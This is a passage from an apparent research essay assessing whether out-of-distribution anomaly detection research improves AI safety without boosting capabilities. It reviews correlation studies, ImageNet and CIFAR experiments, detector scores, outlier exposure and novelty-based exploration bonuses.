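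Most detection research avoids the problem by using fixed models, so a difference in AUROC can't come from a difference in accuracy. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep doing this if a detection score became popular and tracked capabilities closely, because they would be under strong pressure to raise the score in the easiest way, by using a better model. They cite research on images degraded by noise or blur, where early researchers proposed metrics that controlled for capabilities but later work moved towards metrics that did not.

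They would rather build the control for capability into the benchmark, as the RMS calibration error does by leaving out the refinement term. The organisers of a detection benchmark could supply several fixed models, trained in different ways, and accept only detectors as entries. This would control for capability and show which detectors depend on one kind of training. A single model would be a poor choice, because Krumpl and colleagues found that many post-hoc detectors do better on models trained with a standard recipe than on models trained in other ways.

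### Limits of the correlation

A correlation across models describes how past models happened to differ, so it does not measure the effect of a research project. One reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* pointed out that newer models may be more capable and also have had more safety work, so the two scores would rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. The reader added that researchers could artificially lower a correlation by including more models with safety measures.

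A co-author agreed that the correlations are not causal and that they depend on the choice of models and capabilities benchmarks, but defended them as a practical starting point for predicting which safety problems will persist as models grow. The co-author thought the method made most sense within a single class of models trained with similar techniques. This defence is reasonable, but it means the correlations can't show what a particular line of research would do. To estimate the effect of a detection method, researchers can train the same model with and without it and compare both scores. That experiment still wouldn't measure any spillover to other teams' research.

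Small samples make the correlations even less reliable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied R-Judge, a benchmark on which models read records of AI agents at work and decide whether the agents behaved unsafely. The correlation between the share of harmless records judged harmless and MMLU accuracy was 0.85 for the first nine models, but fell to 0.16 with 20 models. The study by Ren and colleagues has a larger sample of 26 chat models, but eight are versions of Qwen-1.5 and so are not independent.

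The R-Judge results also depended on which kind of mistake counted. When Wang and colleagues averaged success on harmless and unsafe records, the correlation with MMLU was 0.71. A model's general knowledge can evidently correlate more strongly with its ability to catch unsafe behaviour than with its ability to avoid false alarms. Researchers measuring a trend for anomaly detectors could have the same problem, so they should check false alarms at a fixed detection rate as well as the AUROC.

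A useless benchmark can also have a low correlation with capability. One that scored models by tossing coins would have an expected correlation of zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation isn't evidence that a benchmark is good. One way to check a benchmark is to see whether it agrees with others for the same property. Desai and colleagues found that such benchmarks often disagreed for refusal, safety detection and bias, with some correlations near or below zero. They don't treat this as proof that the benchmarks are bad, because a property such as bias may have several unrelated parts.

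Wang and colleagues ran a stricter version of this check. They removed the part of each safety score that capability predicted and compared what was left. Scores on two tests of whether models comply with harmful requests were still correlated, at 0.72 across 19 models. For anomaly detection, the equivalent check would be whether methods that lie above the trend on one set of anomalies also do so on others. If they don't, the gain may be specific to one test.

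A high correlation also doesn't rule out gains above the trend. On one of the tests used by Taori and colleagues, standard accuracy predicted accuracy on unfamiliar pictures almost perfectly among ordinary models. Some models trained on much more data still beat the trend on the tests of unfamiliar pictures, though the gains were small, between one and two points in several cases.

The correlation also doesn't show how good the safety score will get. In the invented trend above, the correlation is 100%, yet the AUROC stops at 90%, a ceiling like the one in the 2022 ImageNet plot. Another reader of the forum post raised a related point about the slope of the trend, and a co-author agreed that it matters. If safety scores barely change as models become more capable, a method aimed at safety can still stand out, even when the correlation is high.

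A high correlation may even be a result of successful safety research. The post's ideal is to find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capabilities. If every leading developer adopted a good detection method and kept improving it, the most capable models would also be the best detectors. Someone who saw only the correlation might conclude that detection had improved as a by-product of capability and that the research had been unnecessary.

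## Whether more capable models detect anomalies better by default

The first premise is that more capable models will not become good anomaly detectors by default, but quite a lot of the evidence goes against it. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, because researchers can hold back some classes during training and use them later as anomalies.

### Better classifiers are often better detectors

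Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tested whether accurate classifiers are also good at noticing that an image belongs to none of the classes they know. One might expect the opposite, since a model that fits its own classes very closely could learn little that applies to others. The team trained a small network in three ways on several collections of small images, holding back some classes each time. With CIFAR-10, for example, the network learned six of the ten classes and the other four served as anomalies. The correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC was 0.95. (This is a Pearson correlation, which is 1 when all the points lie on a rising straight line.)

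That figure probably exaggerates the link, because it pools results across the image collections. Handwritten digits are easy to classify, and an unfamiliar digit is fairly easy to spot. Both tasks are harder on TinyImageNet, a set of everyday photographs with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones. Differences between the collections could therefore produce a high correlation even if, within each collection, better classifiers were no better at spotting unfamiliar images.

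The team's ImageNet experiment avoids this problem. All the models classified the same 1,000 categories and were tested on the same two sets of 1,000 new categories, one easy and one hard. The hard set's categories were closer in meaning to the known ones. The correlation was 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy set. Within the ResNet family of networks, it was 0.99 and 1.00, respectively.

Vaze and colleagues then tried to improve detection just by improving the classifier. They trained the standard model for longer, varied its training images more and used label smoothing, which sets the model's target confidence below 100%. They also used the largest logit as the score instead of the maximum softmax probability. The resulting detector achieved the best reported results on four of six benchmarks. The same training also improved the leading specialised method, but its performance ended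 up almost level with that of the simple detector.

This is strong evidence against the premise. The training techniques, which came from ordinary image classification, removed most of the advantage claimed for specialised research. Changing the score was detection research, but a very small piece of it.

In *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) evaluated far more models, using 525 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. They built a separate test for each model by measuring its average confidence on each unfamiliar category, sorting the categories by that confidence, and taking groups at eleven levels of difficulty. The hardest level contains the categories that the model most readily mistakes for familiar ones.

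Across all the models, accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with detection. The correlation was between 0.6 and 0.73 for most difficulty levels, but only between 0.34 and 0.43 among the most accurate fifth of the models. Some of that drop is expected, because a correlation tends to be weaker among models with similar accuracy. Even so, accuracy is a poor guide to detection when choosing between the most accurate models.

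At the hardest level, every model was close to chance, partly because the test uses each model's own worst categories. But nearly all the models failed on some of the same categories. For example, the viceroy butterfly looks like the monarch, an ImageNet class, except for a black line across its hindwing. Each of the 525 models labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

### Calibration as an explanation

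Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. Classifiers usually learn by minimising a proper scoring rule, a loss that is lowest in expectation when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. With unlimited training data, the model with the lowest possible loss would be perfectly calibrated. Real training data is limited, but a model that makes fewer errors on new test images is presumably closer to this ideal, so its confidence should be low wherever it is likely to be wrong. A classifier always mislabels images from classes it wasn't trained on, so its confidence should be low on those too.

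The last step is weak because calibration only concerns inputs from the same source as the training data. Even an unlimited supply of cat and dog photographs would contain no aeroplanes, so nothing in the loss makes the model unsure about aeroplanes.

There is limited evidence for the explanation. Krumpl and colleagues found that models with a lower calibration error detected anomalies better, but the correlation was only −0.17. Nearly all of it came from models trained to resist adversarial images, with little or no correlation among models trained in other ways.

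Galil and colleagues measured how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones on familiar images. Across all the models, this measure predicted anomaly detection less well than accuracy did, with correlations of 0.4 to 0.5. Among the most accurate fifth of models, it predicted detection better than accuracy did, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.77. So once models are accurate, whether their confidence drops when they make mistakes may matter more for detection than how many mistakes they make.

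### One network trained in 56 ways

Large networks are usually more accurate than small ones, but they may also have richer internal features for a detector to use, so comparing the two can't show whether accuracy itself helps. Krumpl and colleagues therefore used one network design, ResNet-50, and one set of training images, ImageNet, and varied only the training recipe. None of their 56 models was trained for anomaly detection. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each model, using eight sets of anomalies that ranged from categories close to ImageNet's own to handwritten digits and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor.

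Anomaly detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the level of the standard recipe (Spearman correlation 0.38), and declined slightly above it (−0.082). Over the whole range, the correlation was 0.04. Every category of anomaly showed the same rise and fall.

Most of the models in the rising part of the trend had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist manipulated images. The rise mainly shows that heavy adversarial training harms both classification and detection, so it is weaker evidence of progress than it seems.

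The coefficients also pool results from all 21 detectors, and the large differences between detectors obscure any effect of accuracy. Galil and colleagues got their 0.65 with a single score, the maximum softmax probability, so it isn't directly comparable with the pooled coefficients. The effect of the training recipe is clearer in individual models. The table lists some of them, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and anomalies.

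| Training recipe | Accuracy (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (least accurate version) | 54.6 | 70.6 |
| AutoAugment | 77.5 | 89.5 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| PixMix (long version) | 78.2 | 87.3 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 74.3 |

AutoAugment and MixUp produce almost equally accurate models, but their AUROCs differ by more than five points. TorchVision 2, a modern recipe that combines MixUp and CutMix with several other techniques, has the best accuracy in the table and nearly the worst detection. PixMix is more accurate than standard training and keeps most of standard training's detection ability.

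### Why some training tricks hurt detection

MixUp blends images and their labels, so the model is trained to answer 60% cat and 40% dog for a picture mixed in those proportions. CutMix does something similar by pasting part of one image into another. Both train the model to spread its confidence across classes, which makes it a better classifier but tends to shrink its largest internal signals. Many detectors rely on those signals, which are normally stronger for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

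Krumpl and colleagues checked this by examining the features just before the network's final layer. With MixUp, the features were smaller, varied less, and spanned fewer independent dimensions. CutMix had a somewhat stronger effect. With TorchVision 2, the features collapsed, and values close to zero became more than a hundred times as common.

The team then used the largest logit to detect iNaturalist photographs of wild species. The FPR95, for which lower is better, was 31% with the standard recipe, 58% with MixUp, 71% with CutMix and 78% with TorchVision 2. The FPR95 of ReAct, a detector that clips unusually strong features, rose from 17% with the standard recipe to 89% with TorchVision 2. Detectors that use distances between features, or statistics from many layers, worsened much less.

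The more accurate models had not lost all the information needed to recognise anomalies, since some detectors could still find it. Much of the decline came from detectors that suited the old training recipe and failed on the new ones. The pairing of model and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with about 10% for the model alone and 7% for the detector alone. If that pattern continues, someone will have to recheck detectors, and sometimes redesign them, whenever training methods change.

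In a smaller experiment, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024, *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without MixUp. MixUp raised accuracy from 95.5% to 95.8%, but it lowered the AUROC of the largest-logit score from 94.4% to 86.6% when the anomalies were images from other datasets. On four tests with held-out or closely related classes, the AUROC hardly changed, from 90.3% to 90.7%, so the harm evidently depends on the kind of anomaly.

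Wang and colleagues also report that as accuracy increases, detection improves on small datasets and worsens on large ones. They mention this in one sentence, without a coefficient, and they compared only a few training methods. Krumpl and colleagues think the comparison missed the rising part of the curve because it covered too narrow a set of models.

The same paper also found that a method designed to detect anomalies can do worse than ordinary training, which is awkward for supporters of detection research. The method, outlier exposure, came close to a perfect score on CIFAR-10 but fell behind ordinary training on larger datasets. The average AUROC for new categories was 84.1% with ordinary training, 80.8% with outlier exposure when the training anomalies were pictures of places, and 71.1% when they came from a large web collection. Wang and colleagues suggest that outlier exposure did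 well on small datasets because its training anomalies resembled the test anomalies.

### What a fixed network leaves out

Holding the network fixed is the right way to isolate the effect of a training recipe, but it is less suitable for predicting the effect of ordinary progress, which also brings larger networks and more data. The ResNets for which Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of nearly 1 probably differed mostly in size, while the ResNet-50s with a correlation near 0 differed only in recipe. Both results can be right, because making a network larger may improve both classification and detection, while getting more accuracy from the same network may come at the expense of detection.

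Krumpl and colleagues tested four vision transformers, a newer design that applies the architecture behind language models to images. Trained only on ImageNet, these models classified images better than the ResNets but did not detect anomalies better. The team suspects that researchers have unintentionally tuned their detectors to older networks like ResNet. Four models are too few to show much about the effect of scale.

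Faulty tests make it harder to tell whether more capable models detect anomalies better. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 images from each of the popular sets of ImageNet anomalies and found that many contained objects from known ImageNet classes. For example, one photograph of a flying fox has oranges in the background, and "orange" is a known class. A strong model that confidently recognises the oranges is marked as missing an anomaly, while a weaker model that is unsure because it recognises nothing is credited with detecting one.

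The share of such mislabelled images was 41.6% in the hard set that Vaze and colleagues built, 53.4% in their easy set, and 38.2% in the images that Galil and colleagues used. A perfect detector would rank every real anomaly above the normal images, but it would treat a mislabelled image like any other normal image and rank it above them only half the time. Its AUROC on the easy set would therefore be 0.466 × 100 + 0.534 × 50, or about 73%, which is lower than the 80% that Wang and colleagues measured on that set with an ordinary ResNet-50.

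These errors lower the best models' scores most, so they could hide some of the benefit of capability. They may partly explain why the correlation was weaker on the easy set and dropped among the most accurate models. They could also create a false ceiling like the 88% AUROC that Hendrycks and Mazeika read off their 2022 plot, if the anomalies in that plot had the same problem. They can't explain the whole decline at high accuracy, though, because it also appeared with handwritten digits, which contain no ImageNet objects.

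### Pretraining on more data

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) provided the best early evidence that scale helps. The researchers used a difficult test in which a model trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 has to flag images from CIFAR-10, whose classes are similar. The best earlier method had an AUROC of about 85%. They fine-tuned vision transformers on CIFAR-100 that had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. With the best of these models, the maximum softmax probability alone reached 92%, and a score based on the distance to the nearest known class reached 96%, about the same as the researchers scored when they tried the task themselves.

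A better model with the simplest available score added about seven points, and a better score added another four. Ordinary progress in models helped more than detection research here, though both helped.

Higher accuracy does not explain the vision transformer's better anomaly detection, at least not fully. BiT, a large ResNet pretrained on the same data, was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100 than a standard vision transformer (91.6% versus 91.0%), but its AUROC with the distance score was lower (90.1% versus 95.5%).

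Galil and colleagues later confirmed that pretraining on ImageNet-21k helps, by comparing pairs of models that differed only in whether they had this pretraining. It helped most with easy anomalies. With harder ones, the most useful technique was distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs. Developers use distillation to improve capabilities, so this benefit also comes by default. Some vision transformers were the best detectors of all, but others trained on a similar amount of data were unremarkable, and the researchers could not identify why. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found that more pretraining data generally helps and that the type of pretraining matters a great deal.

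Galil and colleagues took their unfamiliar categories from ImageNet-21k, so the pretrained models had already seen them, which weakens the evidence. Vaze and colleagues discount a vision transformer's unusually good result in their study for the same reason. The problem probably affects the CIFAR results too, since ImageNet-21k has many animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10.

A comparison by Fort and colleagues fits this suspicion. A transformer pretrained without labels had an AUROC of 88.8%, while one pretrained with labels, which they stopped early so that the two had about the same accuracy, reached 93.1%. Learning the names of the "unfamiliar" categories may partly explain the gap. The model without labels still beat the earlier record.

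### Models trained on much of the web

A model trained on a large part of the web may have already seen every class that researchers could use as an anomaly. Krumpl and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding every model trained on any data from outside ImageNet, but this also excluded the most capable models. The alternative is to let a person define what is normal, as CLIP users do when they list the classes they want.

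CLIP detects anomalies well. Galil and colleagues gave it only the names of the ImageNet classes, with no further training, and its best version detected anomalies better than 96% of the other models. It was strongest on the easier half of the test. Fort and colleagues had earlier given CLIP the names of both the normal and the anomalous classes, and it reached an AUROC of 94.8% on the CIFAR test, though knowing the names of the anomalies in advance makes the problem much easier.

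With a list of this kind, detection is close to ordinary recognition. If the list contains cats and dogs, CLIP can reject a photograph of a lorry because it can recognise lorries. Better recognition should make it better at rejecting them, so this form of detection probably does improve with capability. But detecting that an input doesn't belong to the task is different from the original problem, and gives little indication of whether the model is about to fail on something unlike its training data. For example, the model may misclassify an unusual cat even though cats are on the list.

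Language models have the same difficulty. Ganguly and colleagues avoided it by treating harmless prompts as normal, regardless of what the language model had seen in training, but their result provides little evidence about whether a more capable model would have improved the detector. The large comparisons of language-model benchmarks contain no equivalent of the ImageNet correlations.

The closest evidence is mixed. On R-Judge, models with more general knowledge tended to be better at judging whether AI agents had behaved unsafely. But Hofmann and colleagues greatly reduced the share of missed anomalies on one summarising task by changing only the detector. This suggests that better detectors could still extract a lot from an existing model, at least on that task.

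### Would a more intelligent model need a detector?

The post that Hendrycks co-wrote lists the objection that more intelligent models will detect anomalies easily, and some evidence supports it. A model that knows both monarch and viceroy butterflies can look for the black line on the viceroy's wing. Other anomalies will stop being a problem, because a broadly trained model can label a photograph of an aeroplane correctly.

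The post's reply is that even a superintelligence would miss some early signs. That doesn't show that human researchers would be the ones to improve its detection, since the superintelligence could do that research itself.

A better reply is that recognising an anomaly is different from raising an alarm. A fallback needs a score for every input, a threshold, and a known rate of false alarms. For example, the ResNets trained with modern recipes were better classifiers, and some detectors could still find signs of an anomaly in their features, but the usual scores no longer picked up those signs. Similarly, a language model that can explain why a request is strange when asked may otherwise carry on without comment. Developers could train it to flag such requests, perhaps easily, but they would still have to test whether it does so reliably.

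This makes a weaker version of the premise plausible than the one its proponents give. Much of the improvement in detectors has come from general progress in AI, especially larger models and more pretraining data, but that progress has sometimes made detection worse. Developers therefore can't assume that their next model will detect anomalies better than the last. Researchers also can't assume that a new detection method will stay ahead for long, since a single generation of pretrained transformers overtook the specialised methods on the CIFAR test. The case for dedicated research is stronger where scale doesn't seem to help, such as against adversaries who adapt to the detector.

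## Whether detection research makes models more capable

Detection research could in turn make models more capable. The argument's second premise is that it does so very little. The main reason, as the post that Hendrycks co-wrote points out, is that most detection researchers work with fixed models, whose accuracy stays the same.

This reasoning is correct for the model itself, but detectors have other uses. A score for how unfamiliar an input is can help an AI agent explore or help a developer choose training data.

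### Better scores from a fixed model

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score as a replacement for the maximum softmax probability. For a classifier with logits z₁ to z_K, the energy of an input is

E = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

An input with higher energy counts as stranger. The cat photograph with logits of 4 and 1 has an energy of −log(57.3), or −4.05. The aeroplane with logits of 2 and 1.5 has an energy of −log(11.9), or −2.47, so it counts as stranger than the cat.

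The softmax function depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their size. Logits of 10 and 7 give the same top probability as logits of 4 and 1, which is 0.95, but the first pair has an energy of −10.05 and the second −4.05. Liu and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 whose top probability was 1.0 for a normal image and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number. A softmax detector could hardly tell the two images apart, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

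Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar inputs because it raises the logit of the correct class. This argument is incomplete because the training loss does not determine the level of the energy. Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the loss. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the energy score still missed fewer anomalies than the softmax score on all six anomaly sets, though its AUROC was lower on two of them.

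The Mahalanobis score uses the model's embeddings instead of its logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute it as follows:

1. Run the training images through the finished network and record each embedding.
2. Average the embeddings of each class c to find its centre, μ_c.
3. Compute one covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how far embeddings spread around their class centres in each direction.
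4. For a new input with embedding f, compute (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c) for every class. The smallest result is the anomaly score.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal inputs vary little. Suppose embeddings have two independent coordinates, with variances of 4 and 1. An input two units from the centre along the first coordinate scores 2²/4 = 1, while an input two units from the centre along the second scores 2²/1 = 4.

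Lee and colleagues also combine scores from several layers and slightly alter each image before scoring it. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies, the softmax score detected 32.5% of anomalies while accepting 95% of normal images, the basic distance detected 54.5%, and the full method detected 96.4%. The team tuned the full method on 1,000 images of the same kind of anomaly, which gave it an advantage.

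Liu and colleagues compared several methods on one CIFAR-10 network. In the table, an anomaly counts as missed if it passes the threshold that 95% of normal images pass. The detection figures are averages over six sets of anomalies. The last two methods retrain the network.

| Method | Anomalies missed (%) | AUROC (%) | Classification error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 51.0 | 90.9 | 5.16 |
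| Energy score | 33.0 | 91.9 | 5.16 |
| Mahalanobis score | 37.1 | 93.3 | 5.16 |
| Outlier exposure | 8.5 | 98.3 | 5.32 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 3.3 | 98.9 | 4.87 |

The same pattern appears on a larger scale in the OpenOOD benchmark. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran 19 post-hoc detectors on one ImageNet classifier. On the harder anomalies, AUROC ranged from 50% to 78% across detectors, while accuracy stayed at 76.18%. Accuracy had to stay the same because the same unmodified network always predicted the labels.

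### Retraining the model

The fixed-model argument doesn't apply to outlier exposure, which trains the classifier on a large, varied collection of anomalies as well as its normal data. The training loss has two parts:

Loss = (average of −log p_y over normal examples) + λ × (average of −(1/K) Σ log p_k over anomalies)

Here p_y is the probability the model assigns to the correct class, p_k is the probability it assigns to class k, and K is the number of classes. The first part is the ordinary classification loss. The second part is smallest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all the classes, and λ sets its weight. If the cat–dog classifier gives an aeroplane a 95% probability of being a cat, the second part is 1.52. If it gives each class 50%, the second part falls to 0.69, its lowest possible value.

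Energy fine-tuning similarly penalises normal images whose energy is above one limit and anomalies whose energy is below another.

The post Hendrycks co-wrote says that methods like these, which change the model's internal representations to suit detection, are not very useful for making models more capable in general. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) gives this some theoretical support. It proves that the ideal solution to energy fine-tuning has the same class probabilities as the ideal ordinary classifier. Its energy only separates normal data from the training anomalies. In principle, a model can therefore learn detection without becoming any better or worse at its original task. Real networks have limited data and never reach the ideal, so their accuracy can rise or fall.

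In practice, a model's capability usually falls a little. Zhang and colleagues tested outlier exposure with training anomalies from different categories than the test anomalies. The table compares outlier exposure with ordinary training and the maximum softmax probability.

| Normal data | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, harder anomalies (%) | AUROC, easier anomalies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1 → 94.6 | 88.0 → 94.8 | 90.7 → 96.0 |
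| CIFAR-100 | 77.3 → 76.8 | 80.3 → 88.3 | 77.8 → 81.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 86.4 → 85.8 | 83.3 → 84.8 | 90.1 → 89.0 |

Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by about half a point each time. On the small images, it improved detection by roughly four to eight points. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, it slightly improved detection of harder anomalies and slightly worsened detection of easier ones.

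Other training methods for detection also tend to reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on CIFAR-100 for 12 of them, including outlier exposure, and all 12 were less accurate than ordinary training, by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 15 points. On the full ImageNet, two of six methods were more accurate than ordinary training, by less than 0.4 points. However, these were single runs, and some methods involved extra training. The better of the two, RotPred, also teaches the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated. This is a form of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from labels it can generate itself. Hendrycks and Mazeika list self-supervised learning among the capabilities techniques that also help safety.

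Energy fine-tuning is another partial exception. It lowered the error on CIFAR-10 from 5.16% to 4.87% (4.98% in the paper's text), but raised it on CIFAR-100 from 24.04% to 24.58%. These results support the premise, because more of these methods would have raised accuracy if training for detection were a good way to build better classifiers.

### Novelty as a reward

A detector's accuracy on its original task can't show whether it is useful for anything else. Three claims about other uses are easy to confuse. The first is that the kind of score a detector produces can help build more capable systems. The second is that detection research produced that use. The third, and strongest, is that another paper on detection would make AI more capable. A funder deciding whether to pay for more detection research needs to know whether the third claim is true, but most of the evidence concerns the first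 two.

The clearest use of anomaly detection to improve capabilities is in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge was hard for such agents because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, which leaves them little to learn from. One solution is to add an exploration bonus to the game's reward whenever the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation.

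*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) computes this bonus with two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor network is trained to match the target's outputs on the screens the agent has seen. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs. The predictor has had more training on rooms the agent often visits, so the bonus is small there and large in new rooms.

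The predictor's error is effectively an anomaly score. Burda and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by training the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new examples of that digit was larger when it had seen fewer of them in training.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without it and 4,753 for humans. Agents that received only the bonus, with no access to the game's score, still found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. The bonus also raised the average score on Venture from 0 to 1,859, but it didn't improve scores on Pitfall! or Solaris. It encouraged agents to try things nearby but not to plan far ahead. For example, they rarely learned to save their keys for the two doors at the end of the level. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement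 Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) still used the method in its experiments on the same game.

A novelty score can greatly raise capabilities, at least in some games, but this use did not come from detection research. Burda and colleagues trace their method to research on exploration, including Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work on artificial curiosity, and to a way of estimating a model's uncertainty. Their review of related work doesn't discuss anomaly detection.

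The choice of novelty measure also mattered in their experiments. When the bonus depended on how badly a network predicted what the agent would see next, the agent averaged only 400 points, much worse than with no bonus. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so the network could never predict whether one more step at the edge of a room would take the agent into the next. The agent moved back and forth between two rooms, collecting bonuses for this unpredictability. A better measure of novelty can therefore make an agent much more capable, but the better measure here came from researchers studying exploration.

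An exploration bonus also uses the score in the opposite way to a safety system. The post that Hendrycks co-wrote proposes agents that avoid unprecedented actions, while the bonus rewards agents for seeking them out. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agents had collected the points they could reliably get, the agents often kept doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. The researchers suggest that such moments stayed novel because they were hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

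Novelty rewards could also help in reinforcement learning for language models. A model that always attempts a math problem the same way may never find the method that works, and a bonus for unusual attempts would push it to try others. But nonsense is also unusual, so the developer would need to combine the bonus with a reliable check of the answer, and the check might matter more than the measure of novelty.

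### Choosing what to learn from

Novelty scores could also help with active learning, by picking out the examples most worth labelling. Suppose a company wants labelled photographs of a rare breed of dog, which appears in 1,000 of its million unlabelled photographs, and it can afford to label 1,000. If it chooses them at random, about one will show the breed. If a detector ranks half of the photographs of the breed among the 10,000 strangest, and the company chooses at random from those 10,000, about 50 will.

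The example overstates the detector's usefulness, because damaged files and pictures with no clear subject also look strange. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the model can learn anything from an image. Developers who select text for a language model would face the same problem on a larger scale. A low score could help them remove near-copies of documents they already have, but a high score could mean that a document covers a rare subject or that it is gibberish.

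Hendrycks and Mazeika considered active learning a small risk, partly because it had shared little with anomaly detection. But detection researchers had already named active learning as a possible application of their work, Lee and colleagues in 2018 and Liu and colleagues in 2020. Neither paper tested the idea, so the papers are evidence only that it was easy to think of. That still weakens the suggestion that the two fields would remain separate.

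### Adding to what a model knows

Lee and colleagues also tested their score on another capability, class-incremental learning, which makes their paper the best evidence against the premise. In this setting, a classifier has to learn new classes one at a time without forgetting the old ones. Retraining on the new class alone tends to make a network worse at recognizing the old ones, and retraining on all the classes takes a lot of computation.

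The Mahalanobis score lets a system add a new class without changing the network. The system runs examples of the class through the network, averages their embeddings to find the class centre, and updates the covariance matrix. It then assigns each image to the class with the nearest centre. This works because the score can also serve as a classifier, and on the original classes it was about as accurate as the network's softmax output.

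In one experiment, the network started with half of the CIFAR-100 classes and received the other half one by one. Lee and colleagues measured the area under a curve that plots accuracy on old classes against accuracy on new ones, which is a different measure from the AUROC. Their method scored 40.0%, compared with 32.7% for a softmax classifier whose last layer they retrained each time. In a harder experiment, the network started with all 100 CIFAR-100 classes and received 100 more from ImageNet. Their method scored 22.1%, and the softmax classifier scored 15.6%.

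Here detection research clearly did produce a capability use within the same paper, though a modest one. The softmax classifier was a limited baseline, since the team retrained only its last layer and let it keep only a few old examples. The experiments also supplied labels for every new class, so the system benefited from the distance measure without having to detect new classes by itself.

A system with limited memory could also use an anomaly detector to choose which examples to store, keeping those the detector flags and discarding those the system already predicts well. That could help an agent keep learning after deployment. It would have the same weakness as active learning, because random noise is always unpredictable and could fill the memory with useless examples.

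Other researchers have also borrowed the Mahalanobis score for domain adaptation, which helps a model trained on one source of data work on another source that has no labels. *E-ADDA* (2022) presents a domain adaptation method that includes a detector. It uses the one from Lee and colleagues because it had the best detection accuracy in their comparison, at 95.75% against 91.08% for the next best.

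### Would another detection paper help?

Strong evidence shows that novelty scores have capability uses and that detection research produced some of them, though not the exploration bonus, which had the largest measured effect. The evidence that one more detection paper would make AI more capable is much weaker.

The closest thing to a test is Lee and colleagues' comparison of the Mahalanobis score with ordinary Euclidean distance, which ignores how embeddings spread. Euclidean distance was worse both at detecting anomalies and at learning new classes, where it scored 32.9% in the first experiment, compared with 40.0% for the Mahalanobis score. But this is one comparison on small images with a 2018 network, so it gives little indication of whether the same would hold for today's largest models.

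Most detection papers probably have less spillover, because improvements often don't carry over even from one detection problem to another. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a detector called ASH was the best post-hoc method on ImageNet, but on the harder CIFAR-10 anomalies its AUROC was 75%, compared with 88% for the maximum softmax probability. Krumpl and colleagues found that detectors' performance also depends heavily on how the model was trained. A gain that disappears when the images or the training recipe change is unlikely to carry over to game-playing agents or to selecting text.

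Safety monitoring, exploration and active learning also require anomaly scores with different properties. A safety detector needs a stable definition of normal and a low rate of false alarms. An exploration bonus has to shrink as the agent becomes familiar with a place, and it must be fast enough to compute billions of times. In active learning, a false alarm wastes only one label. Researchers who want a better exploration bonus will probably make faster progress by working on exploration directly.

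Researchers could measure the spillover by putting an old detector and a new one into the same active-learning or exploration system and checking whether the system learns faster with the new one. For a post-hoc detector, this test would be more informative than the ImageNet accuracy check that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, which will always show no change.

Until someone does this, the premise is plausible but unproven for most post-hoc research. It is less plausible for methods that provide a general measure of distance or novelty, such as the Mahalanobis score, because other researchers can easily adapt them. Some spillover is still consistent with the premise, which is only that detection research adds little to capabilities.

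### Declining unfamiliar questions

Abstention is a harder case because the same behavior improves both safety and the product. A model that declines questions it isn't equipped to answer makes fewer dangerous mistakes, and customers may also prefer it to one that guesses.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions, 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar. It answers 95% of the familiar ones correctly, but only 40% of the unfamiliar ones. If it answers everything, it gives 895 right answers and 105 wrong ones. With a perfect detector, it declines the unfamiliar questions and gives 855 right answers and 45 wrong ones. A more realistic detector might catch 95% of the unfamiliar questions and wrongly flag 5% of the familiar ones. The model then declines 140 questions and gives about 814 right answers and 46 wrong ones.

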